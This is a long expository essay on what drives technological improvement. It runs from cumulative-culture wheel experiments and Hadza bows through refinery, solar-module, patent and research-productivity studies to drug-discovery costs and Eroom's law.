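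Two properties of the wheel determine its speed. One is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set spinning. Each weight adds its mass times the square of its distance from the centre, so moving a weight from the innermost position (6.5 centimetres) to the outermost (about 37 centimetres) multiplies its contribution by 33. If a balanced wheel of mass M and moment of inertia I rolls without friction losses on an axle of radius a, its speed after descending a height h is √(2gh/(1 + I/(Ma²))), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Moving the weights inwards lowers I and makes the wheel faster.

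The other property is the position of the centre of mass. If a wheel rolling to the right starts with its centre of mass above and to the right of the axle, the heavy side falls as the wheel turns and gives it an early push. But moving a weight outwards to get this push also raises the moment of inertia. A very fast wheel therefore has three weights close to the axle and the top one a little farther out.

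Derex's team arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials. In each trial, the student chose the weights' positions on a screen, watched an experimenter set up and release the wheel, and saw its speed. Every student after the first in a chain could also see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Part of each student's pay depended on how well the next student's first two wheels did, so they had a reason to pass on good ones. After the trials, each student was quizzed on which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass.

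Scientific American reports that average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, and that the fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. The students closed nearly three quarters of that gap, although each chain tried only 25 of the 20,736 possible wheels. Quiz scores hardly changed, averaging 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would score 3.3. The students therefore knew something about the wheel, but the last ones in the chain seemed to know no more than the first. The 95 per cent interval for the change in score ran from −0.34 to 0.25 points per generation, which allows a rise of at most about one point over the whole chain.

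Each test took about half a minute and gave an accurate speed, so testing did little to limit the students. Their main limits were that they had only five trials each and did not know which wheels to try.

### Why the students' theories did not help

Another 70 students did the same task, but each also wrote the next student a short explanation of what made the wheel fast. Speed rose at about the same rate as before. One reason is that good explanations were rare. Of the 56 that students inherited, only 6 covered both properties, while 15 covered only inertia, 17 only the centre of mass, and 18 neither.

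An incomplete explanation also narrowed what the next student tried. Students who read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced wheel would do. They did better than other students on the quiz questions about inertia but worse on those about the centre of mass. Students who inherited an explanation about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. Some students who inherited no explanation happened to build only balanced wheels, and they too understood inertia better than the centre of mass, so the explanations probably limited what students learned by limiting what they tried.

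The explanations seem to have had some effect. Quiz scores rose by about 0.4 points more per generation in the chains with explanations than in the others, although the interval ran from 0.03 to 0.81.

A later experiment tested how much a good theory helps. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, gave 200 people the same wheel. Four groups of 40 each received a different theory (correct, covering only inertia, covering only the centre of mass, or misleading), and a fifth group received none. After five trials, 45 per cent of those given the correct theory could state it, compared with nobody in the fifth group.

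People who received the correct theory or the one about inertia built faster wheels than people who received no theory. Their advantage was barely statistically significant in the final round, but it also appeared across all trials combined. The theory about the centre of mass did not help, because people who followed it often put the weights so far out that the wheel did not complete its first turn.

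Surprisingly, 30 per cent of the people who had received the misleading theory still wrote it down as their own explanation at the end, compared with none of those who had received no theory. Everyone in this group had seen accurate speeds for the wheels they tried. They had also tried as many different wheels as the other groups, almost five in five trials, although the theory had changed which ones they tried.

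Derex and colleagues describe a similar case in early jet engines. Designers attached the turbine blades too close to the part that sat in the hot gas, so heat spread into the disc that held the blades. Engineers responded by making the disc from a heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel. They took almost ten years to find the simple solution of attaching the blades farther from the hot part.

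The students' theories in 2019 therefore seem to have failed because most of them were poor, not because theory cannot help.

### The challenge from Lyon

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon point out a problem with the quiz. The three possible answers were "wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference", but "no difference" was always wrong. A student who assumed that each answer would be right about equally often might have chosen "no difference" for a third of the questions and lost those points.

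This could certainly have lowered the scores, but it is less clear that it could have hidden a large rise. If students in every generation wasted a third of their answers this way, any real gain in understanding would look a third smaller, so the largest rise consistent with the data would be about one and a half points instead of one.

The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new 24-question quizzes without the "no difference" option, and added a control group that took the quizzes without having used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. In a second experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, people received only partial or degraded information from the person before them. Speed and understanding rose again, and the chains gradually converged on similar wheels. The researchers take this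 as a sign that people reconstruct a design by working out how it functions, rather than simply copying it.

Even if understanding and speed rise together, understanding may not make the wheels faster. Later students start with faster wheels, so they have better examples to learn from. A student who has just seen two fast wheels with their weights close in can answer many quiz questions by picking the wheel that looks more like them. The control group shows that experience with the wheel matters, but not whether understanding leads to speed or the reverse. The 2025 experiment is better evidence because the researchers decided who received which theory. It suggests that understanding makes wheels a little faster.

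Before the Lyon results appeared, Derex and Boyd had replied to an earlier article by Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, they wrote that they had claimed a technology can improve without people understanding it any better, not that reasoning plays no role. They added that laboratory devices are simple enough to work out by looking, which makes reasoning seem more powerful than it would be with a real kayak. Even someone who could work out how to build a kayak alone would also need warm clothes, harpoons and much else to survive in the Arctic, and would not have time to reinvent it all.

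Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, objects in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding* that Osiurak and two colleagues do not make clear whether "technical reasoning" means a special way of thinking or ordinary reasoning about physical things. If it means ordinary reasoning, the experiments show only that people today think when they use tools, which few would deny. Heyes also criticises the other side for treating copying as behaviour that is observed and then reproduced, without explaining what happens in the mind in between.

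### What the quiz measured

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third team's repeat of the experiment, with 90 people at the University of Gothenburg. Wheels again got faster along the chain. Everyone passed on a written explanation, which the researchers scored from 0 to 4. These scores rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and people with better explanations tended to build faster wheels. Quiz scores rose slightly but had no clear relationship with either wheel speed or the quality of the explanations.

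Högberg and colleagues conclude that the quiz was the wrong test, because it asked people to compare pictures of wheels when they had practised building them. If so, the flat scores in Lille are weaker evidence that understanding stayed flat. But the explanations are an imperfect measure too. Each person after the first had read the previous one's explanation, so later explanations may have improved partly because people copied good sentences.

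In one of the three groups in Gothenburg, people passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. This made no clear difference, though it should have strengthened selection. With only six chains in each group, a modest benefit would have been easy to miss. People in all the groups could also discard a bad wheel, whichever two they inherited.

### Guesses that were better than random

Olivier Morin, a cultural-evolution researcher who was not involved in the Lille study, told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is not the same as no understanding. He said that people do not tinker at random and that the students had avoided changes that would have reduced both the wheel's acceleration and its speed.

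The wheels they built support Morin's point. If people placed the weights at random, only one wheel in 144 would be perfectly balanced, because the left and right weights would have to match, as would the top and bottom ones. In the 2025 experiment, even people who had read that some weights should be farther out than others balanced about one wheel in five. In Lille in 2019, students' unbalanced wheels tended to have their centre of mass above and to the right of the axle, where it helps. Derex's team accepted that such intuitions had certainly sped up progress, but could not tell whether they came from schooling, everyday experience or an inborn sense of how objects move.

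This weakens the inference from flat quiz scores to selection. Understanding can contribute a lot to improvement even when it isn't growing, just as a carpenter can keep improving a chair for years without learning anything new about wood. The Lille result is good evidence that improvement does not require growing understanding, but it does not show how fast the wheels would have improved with no understanding at all. To measure that, researchers could run chains in which a computer changes the weights at random and keeps the faster wheel.

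### Bow makers and violin makers

People who make a traditional tool for a living are a better test than students with an unfamiliar wheel. The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with bows. More than 95 per cent of the men own one, and boys start making their own as young as three. Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood studied what these men know about how their bows work, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps.

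The researchers asked bow makers how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. For example, they asked whether the arrow would go faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw or the string sat farther from the wood. The bow makers understood some of these effects but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. Older men did not seem to know more than younger ones, and no one stood out as an expert in how bows work.

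The lack of any clear difference by age is striking, since the people in Lyon apparently learned something from a few minutes with a wheel. Perhaps bow makers learn mainly what they need to make the usual bow, and seldom vary it enough to find out what else matters. They may also have practical knowledge that they could not put into an answer. The study is strong evidence that people can make and pass on an excellent tool with partial understanding, but weaker evidence about how the bow came to exist, because these men inherited its design. Harris thinks researchers should not treat the two hypotheses as mutually exclusive, because some features of Hadza bows and arrows did seem to depend on causal knowledge.

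*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) describes a study of a longer record, the sound holes of violins. Over several centuries, makers of the violin and its ancestors changed these holes from circles to the familiar f-shape, which doubled how efficiently the air inside produces sound. Over the next two centuries the holes grew about 30 per cent longer, which increased the sound power by roughly another 60 per cent. The change was slow enough that small copying errors could explain it, if makers kept copying the louder instruments. But Derex accepts that some makers may have experimented on purpose, which the slow pace does not rule out.

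### From a wheel to a bow

Derex's team thought the wheel was a conservative test of the cultural niche hypothesis, because students who cannot understand a device with two relevant properties are unlikely to understand a bow, which has many more. But complexity also makes trial and error harder. Ten parts with 12 positions each would allow about 62 billion designs. If the parts did not affect one another, someone could find the best position for each in turn with 120 trials, but the parts of a bow do affect one another. The wheel experiment cannot show whether extra complexity hinders understanding or blind search more.

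Boyd told Scientific American about a 2015 experiment in which he and Derex had people build virtual totem poles, which required making tools to make other tools. People who could learn from others had an advantage over people who worked alone, and it grew as the task became more complicated. This is good evidence that copying is valuable, but people may also have copied others' understanding.

The wheel is also easier to test than most real technologies. A hunter who changes his bow has to judge the result from shots that vary for many other reasons, and a bad change may leave him without a meal. Högberg and colleagues add that participants in these experiments never handled the wheel. They moved sliders on a screen, and some in Gothenburg were surprised to discover a real wheel in front of them.

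Derex has since drawn a distinction that limits what we can conclude from his own experiment. One kind of progress improves a design that relies on a fixed set of natural effects, and it eventually reaches a limit. Moving weights on a wheel is this kind of progress, which may need very little reasoning. Homing pigeons can also make progress of this kind. When researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird in a pair with a new one, the pairs found increasingly direct routes home and did better than pairs that stayed together.

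The other kind of progress brings in a new natural effect, as the bow did by storing energy in springy wood. Derex argues that the chance of someone making a bow by accident is effectively zero, because the work is hard and a half-finished bow is useless. Somebody has to see what springy wood could be good for and put in effort before there is any reward, which he thinks probably requires causal reasoning. On this view, selection can explain much of how the bow improved, but reasoning played a larger part in its invention.

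The Lyon team unintentionally made a small change of the second kind when they rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle instead of a wooden one. Högberg and colleagues give its maximum speed as 230 metres per hour, about 50 per cent higher than the 154 in Lille, although other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed. The students in Lille, who could not change the axle, had raised the average speed by 18 per cent over five generations.

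## What surveys of many inventions show

The steam engine and the ammonia catalyst are unusually well documented, but they may not be typical of technology as a whole. To find out where most progress comes from, some economists have added up the savings from decades of changes to one product, and others have used patents or employment records that cover a whole economy.

### Rayon plants and oil refineries

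In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) used thirty years of DuPont's cost records from several plants that made rayon, an artificial fibre, to measure how much each source of improvement had contributed. He found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the gain in efficiency. He also found that minor technical changes together had cut costs more than major ones, a result the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg drew attention to in *Inside the Black Box* (1982).

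Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, reached a similar conclusion about cracking, which splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones that can be sold as petrol. He identified nine commercially successful processes, starting with one that William Burton of Standard Oil of Indiana introduced in 1913. Enos divided the life of a process into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant, and the beta phase covers all later improvement. For four of the processes he worked out the labour, fuel, raw material and capital needed to make enough petrol for a fixed amount of transport. The following table sets Burton's first plant at 100:

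| Process | Labour | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, new (1913) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Burton, improved (1922) | 16 | 54 | 62 | 77 |
| Tube and Tank, new (1922) | 22 | 44 | 65 | 53 |
| Tube and Tank, improved (1938) | 8 | 31 | 38 | 29 |
| Houdry, new (1938) | 8 | 10 | 48 | 41 |
| Fluid, new (1942) | 1.4 | 23 | 35 | 25 |
| Fluid, improved (1955) | 0.7 | 8 | 26 | 38 |

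A new process was often no better at first than the improved version of the old one. The first Tube and Tank plant needed about a third more labour and slightly more raw material than a mature Burton plant. If we divide the savings by logarithms, as for the steam engine, improvements after the first plant account for 72 per cent of the saving in labour, 80 per cent of the saving in fuel, nearly all of the saving in raw material and about half of the saving in capital. These shares are approximate, partly because Enos had no figures for an improved Houdry plant, so any progress on it counts towards the introduction of the Fluid process. He also measured capital in the prices of each year, and refinery construction costs more than doubled between 1942 and 1955, which hides some of the later savings in capital.

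The shares measure when the savings arrived, but not what made them possible. Burton's equipment had to stop every day or so for cleaning, while Tube and Tank could run continuously. The improvements of the next sixteen years were made to a continuous process, so whoever thought of continuous cracking deserves some credit for them. The Fluid process, which circulates a powdered catalyst that behaves like a liquid, is a more extreme case. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, it was no more profitable than existing processes when it appeared in 1942, and engineers realised its potential only over the next fifty years.

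Enos counted larger plants and advances borrowed from other industries as beta-phase improvement, along with growing skill in running the equipment, so not all of it was tinkering. His sample contains only successful processes, so it doesn't show how many others failed. For the successful ones, an average of about 13 years passed between the underlying invention and the first commercial plant.

### Improving existing products

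Rayon and petrol are both made in large plants that lend themselves to gradual improvement. *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) covers a wider range of industries, using census records of employment at all private American businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. It estimates how much productivity growth came from firms improving their own products, from firms displacing competitors' products, and from entirely new products.

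No one directly records how much growth comes from displacement, so Garcia-Macia and colleagues inferred it from employment data. A firm that takes over a rival's product tends to gain many workers at once, while the rival loses them. A firm that improves its own product usually grows only a little. If displacement caused most growth, large jumps in employment should be much more common than small ones. The researchers built a model with all three kinds of innovation and adjusted it until it roughly reproduced the observed pattern of firms hiring, shrinking and closing.

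They estimate that firms' improvements to their own products produced 59 per cent of productivity growth in the first decade, 64 per cent in the second and 73 per cent in the third. Between the first and third decades, the share from displacement fell from 28 to 23 per cent, and the share from new products fell from 13 to 5 per cent. In the first decade, the average improvement raised a product's quality by 7.5 per cent.

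The result depends on the model, which fits some of the data poorly. Between 2003 and 2013, firms that grew less than threefold created 36 per cent of new jobs, but the fitted model gives only 21 per cent. The mismatch is serious because small changes in employment are the main sign of firms improving their own products. Such improvements may have been even more important than the model implies, or many firms may have grown slightly for reasons unrelated to innovation, such as a good location.

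The study's "improvement" category is also very broad. In slides on the study, Garcia-Macia and colleagues give the Boeing 777 as an example of an improvement on the Boeing 747. The 777 was a new aircraft that thousands of engineers worked on for about five years. The slides also list it as creative destruction, because it competed with the Airbus A340. The category therefore depends on who made the older product and has little to do with how much thought or testing went into the new one.

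### Why size does not reveal method

A small improvement can take a great deal of thought, so the size of an improvement doesn't by itself show whether it came from trial and error or from intelligence. An engineer may spend months modelling the flow of heat through a refinery to save 1 per cent of its fuel. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* says that none of the later changes to the Fluid process equalled the genius of the original concept, but that all of them required "acute awareness and substantial effort".

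Large improvements can also come by luck. In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, was working on refrigerants when he found that the gas in one of his cylinders had turned into a white, slippery solid, later sold as Teflon. Plunkett was alert enough to investigate the solid instead of throwing it away, but no theory had led him to look for it.

The size of an improvement can be weak evidence of how it was found. Suppose nine in ten improvements found by trial and error are small, and so are eight in ten of those found by reasoning. If both methods produce equally many improvements, a small one has a 53 per cent chance of having come from trial and error (0.9/1.7), compared with 50 per cent for an improvement of unknown size. Size would be much stronger evidence if reasoning usually led to large improvements, but nobody has shown that it does.

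These studies support Hanson's claim that progress consists mostly of many small steps, and they count against the idea that a few brilliant inventions account for nearly all of it. To find out what produced the steps, researchers would need to know how many variants people tried for each success and why they chose those variants. The Barbados sugarcane breeders kept such a count, but most firms have no reason to.

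### What made solar modules cheaper

Researchers can sometimes at least trace a fall in cost to the kind of work that produced it. Between 1980 and 2012, the cost of a solar module fell from about $29 to about $1 per watt, in 2015 dollars. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) divided this cost into silicon, other materials, and expenses that depend on the size of the factory, such as labour and equipment. They then wrote an equation relating each of these costs to things engineers can change, including the module's efficiency, the thickness of its silicon wafers and the share of wafers that survive manufacture.

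Dividing the credit among these changes is difficult because their effects multiply. Higher efficiency reduces the silicon needed per watt, which saves more money when silicon is expensive. For each part of the cost, Kavlak and colleagues use a kind of average over the period, L = (C₂ − C₁)/ln(C₂/C₁), where C₁ and C₂ are that part's cost at the start and end. They multiply L by the logarithm of the new efficiency over the old to get the saving due to efficiency. The cost of silicon fell from $10.88 to $0.56 per watt between 1980 and 2001, so its L is $3.48. The L values for all three parts of the cost add up to about $12.30. Efficiency rose from 8 to 13 per cent, so it gets credit for $12.30 × ln(13/8), or about $6 of the $25 saved in those years.

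No single change accounted for most of the fall in cost over the whole period. Higher efficiency contributed 23 per cent, cheaper materials other than silicon 21 per cent, cheaper silicon 16 per cent and using less silicon 14 per cent. When Kavlak and colleagues assigned each change to a broader cause, they credited research and development with 59 per cent of the fall, economies of scale with 22 per cent and learning by doing with 7 per cent. Most of the rest came from the computer chip industry, which had made silicon cheaper.

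The 59 per cent is weaker evidence for the intelligence side than it appears, because of how the categories were defined. Kavlak and colleagues counted a change as research if it needed a laboratory or some other non-routine activity, such as an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it was incremental and came from repeated, routine manufacturing. An improvement found by trying two hundred coatings on an experimental line would count as research even if the team chose the coatings at random. Although random search can produce a smooth cost curve, the small share for learning by doing doesn't show that search played a small part here, only that little of it took place during ordinary production.

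The shares also depend on judgement. Kavlak and colleagues accept that practice on the factory floor may have helped manufacturers make larger wafers and use less silicon. If they attributed both changes entirely to that practice, the share for learning by doing would rise to about 32 per cent and the share for research would fall to about 34 per cent. Their choice of cost equation mattered too. For 1980 to 2001, they attribute 8 per cent of the fall in cost to larger factories, whereas an earlier study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46 per cent.

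Finally, nearly nine tenths of the saving in dollars came before 2001, so those years dominate the totals. If we instead weight the two periods by the percentage fall in each, research accounts for about 54 per cent and scale for about 30 per cent. Between 2001 and 2012, when the typical factory became about 75 times as large, plant size accounted for 36 per cent of the fall in cost.

### Patents that trace back to science

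Another measure of guidance is whether inventors drew on science. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research articles. A patent that cites an article is one step from science, a patent that cites such a patent but no article is two steps away, and so on. They found that 61 per cent of patents connect to an article through some chain of citations, and that 80 per cent of articles with at least one citation connect to a later patent. The typical chain was two to four steps long.

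These chains show that science and technology are closely connected, but not that science guided 61 per cent of inventions. An inventor whose patent is three citations away from an article may never have heard of it. Applicants also cite articles to meet a legal duty to disclose earlier work, and patent examiners add citations of their own. But an engineer who relies on textbook physics has no need to cite anything, so citations can also understate how much science guided invention.

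*Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, 2024) uses the same measure of distance to test whether patents close to science are worth more to the firms that own them. On average, a patent that builds directly on a scientific article is worth about a quarter more than a patent in the same technology with no connection to science. This is contrary to what some managers and scholars expect, because they think valuable inventions come from applied engineering and from users. However, firms that read research papers may also have better engineers and larger budgets, and either could account for part of the difference.

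Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, examined when science helps inventors. They treated an invention as a new combination of existing components and studied about 17,000 American patents granted in May and June 1990. They estimated how strongly an invention's components depended on one another from how easily earlier inventors had recombined them, and used later citations as a measure of its usefulness. Science helped most when the components were highly coupled, meaning that a change to one affected how well the others worked.

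This fits McNerney and colleagues' model, in which connections between parts slow improvement. When parts are coupled, a good idea may fail its test because another part does not suit it, and the engineer may wrongly discard it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* compares products made of independent modules to rolling hills and products with tightly coupled parts to craggy peaks. People can reach the top of a gentle hill by always stepping upwards, but among crags this will probably leave them on a minor peak.

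Fleming and Sorenson suggest that science helps inventors find useful combinations more directly, avoid fruitless ones and continue after bad results. An inventor relying on simple selection abandons a design that tests badly, while one with a good theory may see that it will work once another part has changed. Eugene Houdry, the French inventor of the first practical catalytic cracking process, began his research after the First World War, produced petrol from heavy oil in 1927 and had a commercial plant only in 1936.

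But strong coupling does not by itself make science useful. In BASF's ammonia catalyst, the effect of one additive depended on the others, yet chemists had no theory of the surface that they could use to choose combinations. Fleming and Sorenson's result is an average over technologies in which inventors had some relevant science to cite.

### Falling research productivity

If inventors search a limited set of possibilities by trial and error, they should find the easy improvements early and need more effort for each later one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looks for this pattern in computer chips, farming, medicine and individual firms. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of performance divided by the number of researchers. If performance keeps growing at the same rate while the number of researchers doubles, research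 productivity has halved.

Computer chips are the best-known example studied by Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline in research productivity as 6.8 per cent a year, so the industry has had to double its research effort about every ten years to maintain its pace. Bloom and colleagues found declines in every case they studied. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, notes that Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and found declines in China and Germany as well.

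The simplest model of a search that is running out of easy finds fails for chips, although the pattern certainly looks like such a search. In Kortum's model, yearly improvement is g/a per cent, where g is the yearly percentage growth in draws and a is the Pareto exponent. Doubling every two years is growth of about 35 per cent a year. If draws grew only as fast as the number of researchers, at 6.8 per cent, a would have to be about 0.2. Ten times as many draws would then make the best chip about 100,000 times as good, which is absurd for random guesses from a fixed pool. Either chipmakers' guesses kept getting better, because each generation of chips built on the last and theory and tools improved, or each researcher ran far more trials than before, perhaps by simulating designs on existing chips.

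A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* also disputes the word "harder", objecting that exponential growth is an odd baseline. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add more than 30 million times as much density as the first. With 18 times as many researchers, each would contribute nearly two million times as much as before. Research productivity has therefore risen sharply if measured by transistors added, even though it has fallen sharply if measured by percentage growth. Percentage growth is more relevant to the economy, but the fall in percentage terms doesn't show that researchers have become worse at finding things.

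*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct challenge. It examines separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. Using patents as a measure of ideas, it finds that American firms now get more patents for a given amount of research. Firms whose patenting grows faster also have faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship has been fairly steady over four decades. The growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined.

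Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can divide one invention into several patents or file more of them to deter lawsuits. But if firms had only been inflating their patent counts, the link between patents and productivity should have weakened, and Fort and colleagues found that it had not. Their evidence is a good reason to doubt that falling growth proves a shortage of ideas. However, it covers firms as a whole, so it does not overturn the finding that each doubling in chip density takes far more researchers than it used to.

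Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes the related suggestion that ideas may have become harder to sell. A market also tests ideas, because it lets firms with better products grow at the expense of the rest. If markets now do this less well, economic growth could slow even if inventors propose as many good ideas as ever. Consistent with this, Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate from employment records that firms less than five years old produced 32 per cent of productivity growth between 1983 and 1993 but only 21 per cent between 2003 and 2013. More intelligence would do little to fix a weak market test unless it also helped new firms reach customers.

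### Firms that invest in AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues used job advertisements and employees' CVs to estimate how many AI specialists American companies hired between 2010 and 2018. Companies that hired more of them grew faster and registered more trademarks and more patents on new products. The researchers found little sign that AI had made existing operations cheaper.

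Successful companies can afford more specialists, so growth may have led to hiring instead of the reverse. To address this, Babina and colleagues relied on the fact that some companies had long recruited from universities that were strong in AI. These companies could hire specialists more easily when demand rose, whether or not they were already doing well. This makes a causal effect more believable, but the specialists worked with the narrow predictive systems of the 2010s, before language models were widely used.

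More product patents could mean that AI improved the companies' guesses, or that it let them try more products without improving their guesses. Agrawal and colleagues' model of AI-guided search allows both, because better predictions reduce the number of tests needed for each success and make more searches worth starting. A company's records of abandoned prototypes could help distinguish these explanations. If AI mainly improves guesses, fewer prototypes should fail for each product that reaches the market.

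## Drug discovery

Drug companies leave a better record of the products they abandon than most industries do, because they must test each medicine in set stages and many of the failures become public. Testing molecules also became much cheaper over several decades. Drug discovery therefore shows how much cheap trials help when the tests predict success poorly.

### From molecule to medicine

A typical project starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to be involved in a disease. Robots test a library of molecules, often several hundred thousand, to see which ones act on the target. Chemists then make hundreds or thousands of variants of the best few, looking for one that is potent, reaches the right part of the body and lasts long enough to work. Researchers test that molecule in animals to check whether it is safe enough to give to people.

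Trials in people have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, in perhaps a hundred or more patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results.

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how many projects a company needs at each stage to get one approval:

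| Stage | Projects per approval | Share that fail | Cost per project | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding active molecules | 24.3 | 20% | $1m | $24m |
| Choosing the best few | 19.4 | 25% | $2.5m | $49m |
| Improving them | 14.6 | 15% | $10m | $146m |
| Animal tests | 12.4 | 31% | $5m | $62m |
| Phase 1 | 8.6 | 46% | $15m | $128m |
| Phase 2 | 4.6 | 66% | $40m | $185m |
| Phase 3 | 1.6 | 30% | $150m | $235m |
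| Regulator's review | 1.1 | 9% | $40m | $44m |

The total is $873 million, or about $1.8 billion after adding the cost of tying up money for the 13.5-year process. Other data give similar failure rates. *Drug discovery in ophthalmology* summarises a review of 835 developers between 2003 and 2011, in which about 35 per cent of drugs failed in Phase 1, 68 per cent in Phase 2 and 30 to 40 per cent in Phase 3. About one in ten got from Phase 1 to approval. Cancer drugs do worse, with a chance below 5 per cent of getting through all three phases, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

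Most of the cost comes from failures, so the cost of an approval depends heavily on the success rate in Phase 2. Raising that rate from 34 to 50 per cent would cut the cost by 22 per cent, because a company would need fewer projects at every earlier stage. Making the first three stages in the table free would cut it only slightly more, by 25 per cent.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a hundredfold fall. They called this decline Eroom's law, which, as Scannell explains in an essay for the OECD, reverses the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law of computer chips. By 2010 the industry was spending an average of $2.17 billion on research for each new drug, including spending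 on failed drugs, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*.

Over the same period, most individual steps became cheaper or faster. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays now took less than a thousandth of the labour it had taken 50 years earlier, and the cost of testing a library of molecules against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s. Yet drugs became more likely to fail in trials than they had been in the 1970s.

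Scannell and his colleagues offered several explanations in 2012. New drugs have to compete with a growing stock of good old ones, many of them cheap. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because new pop songs would be hard to sell if each had to be better than the Beatles and the old records were free. They also blamed more cautious regulators, overspending by companies, and too much faith in brute-force screening. Some of these causes are unrelated to how well companies search for drugs. For example, a company may find a good drug for stomach ulcers but drop it because the existing ones already work.

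The decline then stopped. In recent years the FDA has approved roughly twice as many new drugs a year as in the 2000s. Scannell and Bosley saw a real rise in approvals from about 2012 and attribute it to better tests for certain cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes. That may be right, but companies also moved into these diseases because they can charge high prices and run smaller trials.

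### What a better test is worth

Scannell and Bosley argue that the long decline happened because the tests became worse at predicting what would happen in patients. Their model uses the same bell curves as the simple formula for imperfect tests, but in it the company keeps every molecule that scores above a threshold, and it can set a higher threshold if it tests more molecules.

Suppose one molecule in 100 would succeed in patients, the correlation between test scores and true value in patients is 0.5, and a company keeps the top-scoring one in 10,000. In this model, 34 per cent of the molecules it keeps would succeed. If it tests ten times as many and keeps one in 100,000, the share rises to 46 per cent. If it instead raises the correlation to 0.6 without running more tests, the share rises to 52 per cent. Scannell and Bosley find that raising the correlation by 0.1 helps more than a tenfold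 increase in testing over much of the range relevant to drug discovery, and sometimes matches a hundredfold increase.

Extra tests can still help more than a better test when a search is small. If the company keeps the top one in 100, 13 per cent of its choices are good. Ten times as many tests raise that to 23 per cent, while the better correlation raises it to 19. A better test is therefore the better option mainly for companies that already test a lot of molecules, which describes the large drug companies of the 1990s quite well.

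Drug companies use several tests in sequence, and weak tests reject good molecules as well as passing bad ones. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a company runs four tests, keeps the top tenth of molecules on each, and counts a molecule as good if it would rank in the top tenth in patients. When all the correlations are 0.9, the company has to start with 22 molecules for each good one it finds, and 9 per cent of its final choices are bad. When they are 0.3, it has to start with about 739, and 52 per cent are bad. Adding a test can even make the choices worse if its results mostly agree with an earlier test's and correlate only weakly with results in patients.

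The weakness of this explanation is that nobody has measured most of the correlations. Measuring them would require giving people many molecules that had done badly in the laboratory, which would be unethical. Scannell and Bosley accept that estimates will be educated guesses. They think this is partly why companies neglected the problem, since a manager can easily report how many molecules a robot tested last month but not how well the robot's results predict a cure.

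### Good and bad models of disease

A disease model is a substitute for the patient, such as infected cells or a mouse with a tumour. Researchers had an excellent model for hepatitis C, in which the virus's genetic material copied itself inside cells in a dish. They looked for molecules that stopped the copying, and this led to daclatasvir, which acts on a viral protein called NS5A. The protein has no known enzymatic activity, so it was not an obvious target. Combinations that include drugs targeting NS5A clear the virus in more than 90 per cent of patients, according to Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*.

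Scientists also had good models of cystic fibrosis. Faults in a single gene cause the disease, so researchers could put the faulty gene into cells and look for molecules that made its protein work better. In 2019 the FDA approved a three-drug combination that suits about 90 per cent of patients.

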